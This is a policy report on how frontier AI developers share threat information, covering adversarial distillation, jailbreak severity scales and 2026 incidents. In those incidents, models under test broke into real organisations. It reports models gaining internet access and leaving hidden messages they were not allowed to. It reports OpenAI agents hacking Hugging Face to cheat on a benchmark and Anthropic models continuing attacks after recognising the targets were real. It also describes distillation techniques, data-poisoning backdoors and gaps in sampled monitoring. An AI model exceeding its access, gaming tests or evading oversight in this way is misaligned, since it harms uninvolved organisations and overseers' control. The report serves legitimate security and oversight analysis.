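At least for ordinary cybersecurity, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government, and shields them from some lawsuits. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that the Trump administration's approach to AI risks relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible. But the law was due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). A month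 before then, a presidential task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Even if Congress renews the law, it applies more clearly to some of the forum's exchanges than to others. The forum's agreement covers both hostile internet addresses, which are clearly cyber threat indicators, and prompts that get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, which are less clearly so.

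### Adversarial distillation

Journalists have reported on one exchange through the forum, about adversarial distillation. Distillation is a common and legitimate way to make a small, cheap model. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", usually the developer's own model or one whose licence allows this. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone collects the answers covertly, often in breach of the teacher's terms of use.

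#### How the copying works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief dated 23 February 2026, describes five common methods of copying a model by training another model on its outputs. Three target the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The new model can learn more from this reasoning than from answers alone, so developers usually hide most of it from users. To get it anyway, a copier can tell the model to show every step of a hard physics problem, ask it to correct reasoning the copier supplies, or have it mark other answers and explain the marks.

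A simpler method is to send the teacher many carefully chosen prompts and train the student on the replies. The remaining method uses an additional program, called a discriminator, that learns to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. The student trains until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

People who copy a model can pick the skills they want, such as scientific reasoning, coding with tools, or reading diagrams, and get them without the teacher model's safeguards. How much the student model gains depends partly on how many answers they collect and how much computing power they have for training.

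All five methods also have legitimate uses, which is why the forum calls detection a significant technical challenge. For example, a teacher may want every step of the solution to a physics problem, and many companies use one model to grade another's work.

Developers could identify distillers more accurately by comparing the customers they flag. Suppose two developers serve the same million customers, 100 of whom are distilling. Each has a detector that catches 99 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On its own, each developer would flag about 10,100 customers, of whom 99 would be distillers. Only about 200 customers would appear on both lists, and roughly half of those would be distillers.

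The gain would be smaller in practice. The calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, but an honest mathematician who wants long proofs may look suspicious to both. It also assumes that the developers can match customers, but a distiller can use a different name with each. Each developer would also have to give a competitor the details of about 10,000 innocent customers to compare the full lists. Sharing descriptions of suspicious behaviour would be less intrusive, but each developer would then have to find the distillers' accounts itself.

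#### What the companies published and exchanged

The forum's brief names no culprits. Three of its members said more publicly that month, in documents that Meserole cites in his testimony to Congress. On 12 February, Google's threat-intelligence group published an update on attackers that covered distillation, and OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic published *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* on the same day as the forum's brief. OpenAI and Anthropic both identified the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a distiller, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Both accusations come from competitors, but together they are stronger evidence than either alone if the companies reached their conclusions separately.

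In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect distillation attempts that violate their terms of service. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) and other outlets repeated Bloomberg's story, so they add no independent confirmation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, presents the sharing as a plan the companies announced themselves and predicts that they will report Chinese attempts publicly. Bloomberg's wording supports only a private exchange that was already under way.

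These reports don't name Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as taking part in the exchange on distillation, although Meserole testified in June that all six members are party to the general agreement. He also told Congress that clearer legal guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", which suggests the firms were still unsure how much they could tell each other about it.

#### A grievance and a threat

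Their caution is understandable, because distillation is dangerous and also costs the developers money. US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profits a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). When three rivals agree on which customers look suspicious, they protect their own sales as well as the public, who would otherwise be exposed to models without safeguards.

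Asking what harm would remain if the copier paid a fair price helps separate safety concerns from commercial ones. If a copier extracted a model's hacking skills and released the copy without safeguards, paying for the answers wouldn't make the copy less dangerous. If it copied only the model's skill at writing advertisements and sold a cheaper product, the harm would be mostly commercial, and payment would settle it. Real cases are harder because a copier that extracts general reasoning ability can use it for both hacking and advertising.

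The agreement permits nine uses of shared information. A member that receives a tip about a distiller may improve its detection and fix the vulnerability, but the list doesn't include suing the distiller, lobbying against them or dividing up their business. A fair exchange under these rules would focus on the skills that the forum considers dangerous, such as advanced coding and some kinds of science. Outsiders can't tell whether the reported exchange has done so.

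IAPS calls the companies' own defences necessary but insufficient and wants the government to act. It notes Anthropic's point that distillation at scale still takes a lot of computing power, so export controls on chips would limit it. Such controls would also weaken the American developers' foreign competitors, whether or not those competitors copy anyone.

### A government centre for AI threats

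The Trump administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Many industries have had such centres for years, where member companies share warnings about attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director to set up the AI centre.

The plan was mainly meant to warn critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and hospitals. These organisations mostly use AI that somebody else built, so the proposal can be criticised for serving users rather than developers. A centre that warns hospitals and banks about AI-written emails from criminals to their staff would have little reason to collect the information a frontier developer needs, such as reports that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit the developer's engineers.

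In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend a centre where frontier developers and national security agencies exchange intelligence. They worry most that an attacker will secretly change how a model behaves. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. If an intelligence agency learned that a hostile state was planting such documents in public code, every developer that trains on public code would need the warning. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other about poisoned data they have found, but they don't have access to the information an intelligence agency collects.

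Others doubt that a new centre is needed. IT-ISAC, the industry body for information-technology companies, made this case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole likewise told Congress that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than starting from scratch. Both represent existing channels, but the AI-ISAC's slow progress suggests they may well be right about speed. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the AI-ISAC as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No later official statement has reported its opening.

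After an executive order in June 2026, the US government brought AI developers and operators of essential services together to share software flaws that AI models discover and avoid duplicating each other's work, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The same order produced a clearing house called Gold Eagle, which collects reports of these flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get repairs to the companies that need them, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software, so developers would still need another way to share information about jailbreaks or attempts to steal model weights.

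### The SAFE proposal

The newest proposal is a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published on 4 August 2026. The chip maker Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, days after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

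The proposed SAFE system follows the model of NASA's aviation safety system, in which people report problems voluntarily and confidentially so that the whole industry can learn from them. Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. Reviewers would examine everything involved, including the model, its safeguards, its tools and the people running it, and look for failures that recur across companies. They could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use.

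SAFE's best feature is its emphasis on near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there is often no software flaw to patch or identification number to publish. If an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, other companies normally never hear of it, even though they may be running a similar agent behind a weaker boundary.

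SAFE would require more of its participants than the FMF does. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also face deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. By the FMF's definitions, this combines sharing with something close to reporting, although companies would choose to take on the duty. Companies with cautious lawyers will probably be less likely to join SAFE than a purely voluntary exchange, but those that did join would have to share information as well as receive it.

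SAFE was still a draft in August, and the alliance has not announced its adoption since. By October the Linux Foundation was running the alliance, which had more than 100 members and hundreds more companies waiting for approval, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Asked whether members would really share information with rivals, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, pointed to how many had joined, but a company can join without sharing anything. He also said Nvidia wanted to get ahead of Washington's debate about regulating AI, so security isn't the company's only motive.

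A bigger problem is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were not members of the alliance in October, though Microsoft is. Hugging Face could give SAFE its own account of the July break-in, but the reviewers would have to ask OpenAI for a record of what the agents had been doing beforehand.

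## Agreeing on which misuse is serious

A developer with 40 jailbreak reports has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, based on what it thinks an attacker could do with each one. Rival developers may set different priorities even when they share the same reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, its programme on cyberattacks, therefore aims for shared threat models and common thresholds. In 2026 the forum published a report on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and later a draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

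### From a worry to a test

Nobody can directly test the worry that AI might help criminals attack hospitals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) describes how developers break such a worry into parts they can test. They choose an attacker and specify his knowledge, tools and money. They set out the attack step by step, often using ATT&CK or the kill chain, and identify the step that stops most attackers. Then they look for a test of whether a model helps with that step. Realistic scenarios can come from past disasters, and the forum mentions NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017.

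A hypothetical gang can buy ransomware but can't find new software flaws. It has a 90 per cent chance of picking a suitable hospital, a 5 per cent chance of getting into the network, a 50 per cent chance of reaching the important machines from there, and an 80 per cent chance of locking both the files and the backups. Multiplying these gives a 1.8 per cent chance of success. An AI model that always picked a suitable hospital would raise the chance of success to only 2 per cent. A model that increased the chance of getting into the network to 40 per cent would raise the chance of success to 14.4 per cent.

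The developer should therefore test the break-in. It could give the model copies of hospital software with flaws that aren't public and count how many the model finds. It could also compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine, which is closer to the original worry but slower and more expensive. The forum also mentions benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to repair. A high score shows a related skill but doesn't show that the gang would get in.

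The developer can then train the model to refuse help with break-ins, and can watch for customers who ask for it. The developer also needs to update the threat model regularly. If breaking in became easy for everyone, reaching the important machines would be the hardest step, and the developer would need a different test.

### Which risks count as extreme

Safety frameworks are meant for risks larger than an attack that locks one hospital's computers, though that would be a serious crime. In a June 2025 report on risks and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum described four features of the risks that belong in these frameworks: the model adds to what attackers could already do; the harm is severe and widespread, such as many deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage; there is a believable path to the harm, even if it is unlikely; and the harm happens too fast to stop or cannot be reversed.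 The forum has no agreed number for severity, but it points to Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

For cyberattacks, the February report gives destructive attacks on critical infrastructure and major economic damage as examples. The gang's attack on one hospital probably wouldn't be serious enough to count, but the same attack on 300 hospitals in one night might be. Some members also include harm that no attacker intended. Many frameworks cover future capabilities that would give attackers the advantage over defenders. It is hard to judge whether a capability would do this, because finding a flaw is equally useful to someone who wants to repair it.

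### Where members agree, and where they differ

A threshold in a safety framework is the point at which a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. Most members base their thresholds on what the model can do, which is a compromise between two other options. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a rough guide to danger, while the probability of harm is closer to what people care about but very hard to estimate.

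The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds typically include versions of two tests: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

The agreement looks looser when we compare the wording of two members, as the forum quoted it in February.

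| | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What the model can do | What result it could bring about |
| Attacker | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | No skill level given |
| New software flaws | The person can find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can repair them |
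| Whole attacks | Not mentioned | Automated break-in, from start to finish, at a well-protected company |
| Fraud | Not mentioned | Widespread economic damage through scams run at scale |

Suppose a model helps a student with some hacking training find a valuable new flaw, then automates the rest. It would cross Amazon's threshold but probably none of Meta's, because the student still has to guide the search. A model that could run thousands of long, convincing scams might cross one of Meta's thresholds but not Amazon's. Anthropic's cyber safeguards also don't cover scams that don't involve malware. The concern about novices differs somewhat too, since the attacker in Amazon's threshold already has some skill.

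The other members differ in structure as well as wording. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI has two, high and critical. Google DeepMind has a single sentence about help with attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale".

Several thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the forum admits that each developer has to judge for itself what they mean. If novices break into a test network 4 times in 100 without a model and 12 times in 100 with it, the model has tripled their success rate, but they still fail 88 times. One developer could call that increase significant and another could disagree without either breaking its own rules. The forum's members also lack a common definition of a well-protected target.

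The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders. That would help, but a threshold's usefulness also depends on the test. A developer that promised to act at 12 successes in 100 could still test its model on a network that is very hard to break into, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

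The forum says members' thresholds generally don't cover what highly skilled attackers could do with a model's help, even though such attackers (RAND's OC4 and OC5 classes) shape the advice on protecting weights. They may gain less from a model than a novice would, but they could also do far more harm.

The forum also leaves open whether to measure the help a model gives to a single attacker or to all attackers combined. If a model raises a novice's yearly chance of carrying out a serious attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the novice is still very unlikely to succeed. But among 50,000 such novices, the expected number of serious attacks rises from one every two years to five a year.

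### The choice of baseline

Judging how much danger a model adds requires a baseline, meaning what attackers could do without the model. In its 2025 report, the forum described two ways to set one. A developer can compare every new model with the tools that existed in a fixed year, or with those available at the time of the assessment.

At the time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before it took safeguards into account. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with existing tools, which for Meta included other frontier models. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protection. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had to announce it and stay more protective than the competitor.

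A moving baseline can hide gradual growth in danger, which the forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten successive models raises the chance of a severe attack by 10 per cent, each step looks small, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. A fixed baseline would reveal this growth, but it would also make a careful developer block help that anyone can get from a free model, and lose customers for very little extra safety.

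### A scale for jailbreaks

In the summer of 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak showed why a common severity scale might be useful. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon researchers allegedly got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model then found software flaws and wrote code to exploit them. The US government responded with export controls. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the alleged jailbreak narrow and says access to the model ended days after its launch.

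When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it noted that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, and it published a draft scale so that developers and governments could discuss the risks in consistent terms. The company had an interest in a scale that separates narrow jailbreaks from broad ones, but governments need that distinction too.

In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it is a draft, open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Users give a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes what 0 and 3 mean for each score.

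| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing that attackers can't already get from other tools or models | About as much help with attacks as the model would give without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
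| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

A jailbreak's severity combines its scores for capability gain and scope, and its likelihood combines the two ease scores. The user adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high the rating can be. For example, criminals can already pay someone to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same gives them nothing new, so it scores zero for capability gain, however easy it is to use. The forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, and leaves such cases to ordinary measures such as platform rules.

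Both ends of the gain score could apply to a weak model. A complete bypass gives an attacker everything the model could do without safeguards, which seems to merit a 3, but the model may be no better than a free tool, which seems to merit a 0. The ceiling suggests that the score should be 0, though it would help if the final version stated this.

Tom's Hardware finds the forum's draft strikingly similar to Anthropic's, but has no confirmation that the company helped write it. Anthropic's also adds up four scores and assigns the lowest level if the gain is zero. Its highest gain score goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. But the members' own thresholds mostly concern help to novices, so a developer could rate a jailbreak as severe even though it does little for novices.

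### Two invented cases

The scores are easier to follow with two jailbreaks, described only by their results.

With jailbreak A, a model finds previously unknown flaws in hospital software and, in separate tasks, writes malware. It does both as well as it would without safeguards. An expert has to steer it throughout, and the team that discovered the jailbreak spent a lot of money on computing.

With jailbreak B, a model knocks small websites offline and, in separate tasks, writes simple password-stealing programs. Criminals can already get equally good tools for free. Any novice can use the jailbreak after reading a public post, because the model does all the remaining work.

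| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Simple total | 6 | 9 |

Simply adding the scores would rank B above A. Because B's gain is zero, the ceiling keeps its rating at the lowest level, and the developer can deal with it by closing accounts. A's gain score of 3 sets a floor, so the two zeros for likelihood can't make the jailbreak look trivial. A should rank higher because the few people who could use it today would get something they can't find anywhere else.

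Suppose that two years later someone releases a free model that finds the same flaws and writes the same malware. Jailbreak A still works as before, but its capability gain falls from 3 to 0. Its rating falls to the lowest level, even if someone has also published the method, which raises ease of discovery to 3. Hospitals are in more danger than before, but fixing the jailbreak would no longer protect them much, because attackers could use the free model.

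Anthropic illustrates the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. By similar reasoning, Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It treats searches for easier-to-find flaws as low-risk, but still blocks some of those requests as a precaution.

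### How the scale differs from CVSS

Security teams already rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or a victim's click, and how much damage it can do to data and services. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a computer scores close to 10, while one that requires sitting at the machine and reveals a single unimportant file scores near the bottom.

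Both scales combine the damage with the effort needed to cause it, but the CVSS base score doesn't account for an attacker's other options. Log4Shell still scores the maximum of 10 because an unpatched computer is as exposed as it was in 2021. The forum rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, so the rating can fall as those tools improve, even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. A jailbreak rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the rater compared it with.

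Repairing a jailbreak also differs from repairing a software flaw. A supplier can usually fix a software flaw with an update, and customers can check whether they have installed it. After a developer blocks a jailbreak, a slightly changed version may work a week later, so the rating should probably apply to a family of related methods rather than to a single prompt.

The forum's rating also leaves out where the model is running. According to Kumari, Microsoft wants people to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. Jailbreak B would matter far more in an agent that can open customer records. CVSS has optional measures that let a company adjust a score to its own systems, and deployers of agents would need something similar.

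### What a common rating could achieve

The most immediate use of a common rating is to decide which problems to fix first. AI Frontiers cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. No safety team can fix hundreds of problems at once, but with a common rating, it could start with those that help attackers most instead of those that have attracted the most attention online.

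Common ratings would also make disclosures easier to compare. When a company says it fixed a "severe" jailbreak, readers need to know which scale it used. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many companies' models they affect, how many subjects they work on and how good the output is. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models scores 6.95. The formula doesn't include any gain over existing tools, so jailbreak B could score close to 10 if it worked on every model, while the forum would put it at the bottom of its scale.

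Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many outside researchers don't report flaws, or report them to only one of the developers affected. They propose a standard report form and a centre that would pass reports on to every developer concerned. A common severity rating would be easy to add to the form and would help the centre decide which reports to send first.

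The forum's members could also use ratings to decide when to share. For example, they could agree to warn each other within a day of finding any jailbreak rated high or critical. A developer would then have less freedom to wait until it had repaired its own model. But it would also have a reason to rate the jailbreak lower, to avoid the deadline.

### Marking one's own work

A developer is often the best judge of how serious a jailbreak of its own model is, because it knows what the model can do without safeguards. But it also has the most to lose from a critical rating, which could upset customers and, after the Fable 5 case, might lead the government to intervene. Having another member rate the jailbreak wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a rival that finds a jailbreak benefits from a high rating.

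Capability gain is the easiest score to manipulate. A developer can lower it just by arguing that some other tool does nearly as well, and outsiders may not be able to check this without repeating the attack. Anthropic's draft partly guards against this by letting reviewers raise the initial level but never lower it, though this doesn't help if the first score was too low. A better check would be for two members to rate the same jailbreak separately and explain any difference. If they regularly disagreed by more than a point, the forum would know that its definitions were too loose.

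The moving baseline brings back the problem of risk creep. Every powerful model released without good safeguards makes later jailbreaks of other models look less serious, so developers would have less reason to fix them even though attackers had become more dangerous. Tom's Hardware includes models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that can reduce the gain from a jailbreak.

Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools could become circular when one method works on all the leading models. If each of six developers counts the other five jailbroken models as existing tools, all six can claim that their own jailbreak adds nothing and score it zero. The forum could prevent this by comparing a jailbreak only with tools that don't need one. It could also publish a dated list of those tools every year and ask for a second score against a fixed baseline, which would show whether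 the danger was growing even if the first score fell. Tom's Hardware reports that the forum advises against relying on the scale while it is still a draft, so there is time to change it before anyone's repairs depend on it.

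## How incidents changed the shared threat model

The forum's jailbreak scale assumes that a person wants a model's help with an attack. In the summer of 2026, several frontier developers found that during security tests, their models had broken into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The developers had prepared much better for thieves, spies and careless suppliers than for attacks their own models started.

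### Two break-ins that fitted the existing picture

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from before the July incidents. He could read employees' messages, just as a disloyal employee could. Stronger protection for the weights would not have stopped him, because researchers discuss their methods in messages. Limiting who could read each conversation might have reduced the damage.

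The essay also covers a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, on the day Anthropic released it to a limited set of partners. The group used the model through a supplier and didn't need to copy its weights, so a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped it. The FMF had already advised developers in a 2024 brief to require outside companies by contract to follow their security rules, but such a contract helps only if somebody checks how the contractor handles its access.

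Existing threat models already covered both break-ins, under insiders and suppliers. The essay estimates that frontier developers' security roughly matches RAND's SL3, though this is an outsider's judgement, not based on an inspection. It also warns that a model used inside a company could itself become an insider threat. The draft SL5 standard also counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider. People had therefore foreseen the danger before the summer, but few defences addressed it.

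### Models under test break into real systems

Developers measure a model's hacking ability before release to learn which safeguards it needs. They usually switch off some safeguards for these tests, because they learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to attack. The model works in a sandbox, and its task is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text.

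#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped such a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Agents in training runs had been reaching the internet and leaving one another messages since May, although the company had allowed neither. In July, agents stuck on hard tasks in a test called ExploitGym began looking for answers on outside services. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also entered a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and by 19 July they had administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

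TechInformed reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour independently, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its own findings.

The attack was an elaborate form of cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the hidden text, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and refused to take part.

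#### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had entered the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so three organisations were affected in total. The earliest incidents dated from April.

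| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target, including several hundred rows of data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, and further infrastructure at a security company | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
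| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped without being told to |

OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, whereas somebody had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

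Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed operational security but also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view is more convincing because the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognizing that the company was real.

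Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in both companies' incidents the models seemed to be trying to finish their tests rather than pursue goals of their own. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models' motive made little difference to the organisations they broke into.

#### Meta and two further cases

In early August Meta said it was investigating a similar incident, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). A misconfigured test had given one of its models internet access, and the model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the company's internal environment.

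On 4 August OpenAI reported another case, this time in a test environment run by a contractor. That day the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute said that the attempts failed, that it had found no real-world harm, and that no model had escaped its sandbox.

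### How the news travelled

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an internal service fails |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its logs and stops all cyber tests |
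| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the contractor and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other laboratories to check their own tests |
| By 6 August | Meta confirms that it is investigating |

Anthropic says it began its review because of the incident OpenAI had disclosed, and it mentions no private warning through the FMF. Within a day, it found incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. Meta's case became public a week after Anthropic called for reviews, but Meta has not said what led it to the problem.

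Anthropic had previously checked most test transcripts only by sampling them after the tests had finished. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. A random 1 per cent sample would have had a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 per cent sample would have missed them all more than half the time. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

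The news spread slowly within OpenAI. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant the messages seen in May were, and they let testing resume after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If the May observation had reached the FMF's members in early June, Anthropic could have begun its review about seven weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the April incidents, but sharing the observation might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. However, a company can't share a warning under an agreement with other companies until its own security chief has recognised it.

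OpenAI gave few details in its first disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It published the report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. The early notice was enough for Anthropic to start searching. Anthropic also drew on the published details for simulated tests of its own models, which it described on 31 August.

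### One contractor, three developers

Irregular ran the test environments in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents and in the OpenAI case of 4 August. The Hugging Face attack was separate and began on OpenAI's own infrastructure. ComplexDiscovery describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv company, formerly called Pattern Labs, that raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Its clients include all three developers.

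The developers blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular replied that there had been no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack, and that it had no open issues. Both accounts can be true. An ordinary error in one contractor's set-up exposed three competitors' models, much as a flaw in shared software would.

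Developers have good reasons to share a tester. A specialist can offer more varied tests and more independent results than a single laboratory could produce alone, and it can fix a fault for every client at once. But sharing a tester also exposes every client to the same mistakes. The clients might each have caught this one by checking the connection themselves.

Anthropic and Irregular could both have tested every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs while the tests ran, but Anthropic admits that neither did. Anthropic thought the environment was sealed, and it attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Developers and deployers of agents can leave the same kind of gap when each relies on the other's safeguards. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible because it decides which models to hand over and which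 safeguards to remove.

Irregular's staff had also helped write *AI Security Priorities*, the field-wide agenda published that July. Their expertise didn't prevent the error, so a developer needs to check even a security specialist's work.

### The missing entry

A threat model that covers these incidents needs a new row.

| | Weight theft | A model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The developer's model | The systems of organisations that have nothing to do with the test |
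| Attacker | A thief, a spy or a disloyal employee | The model, with reduced safeguards and no human telling it to attack them |
| Route | Into the developer's systems | Out of a test environment, possibly a contractor's |
| Consequence | Someone else runs the model | The developer's own test damages a stranger |
| Defence | Restrict access and slow copying | Seal the environment, watch the model and stop it in time |

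Before the incidents, OpenAI described its work with the FMF on shared threat models in terms of people misusing models for cyberattacks. Its president, Brockman, later wrote in *The Defender's Window*, "We underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models."

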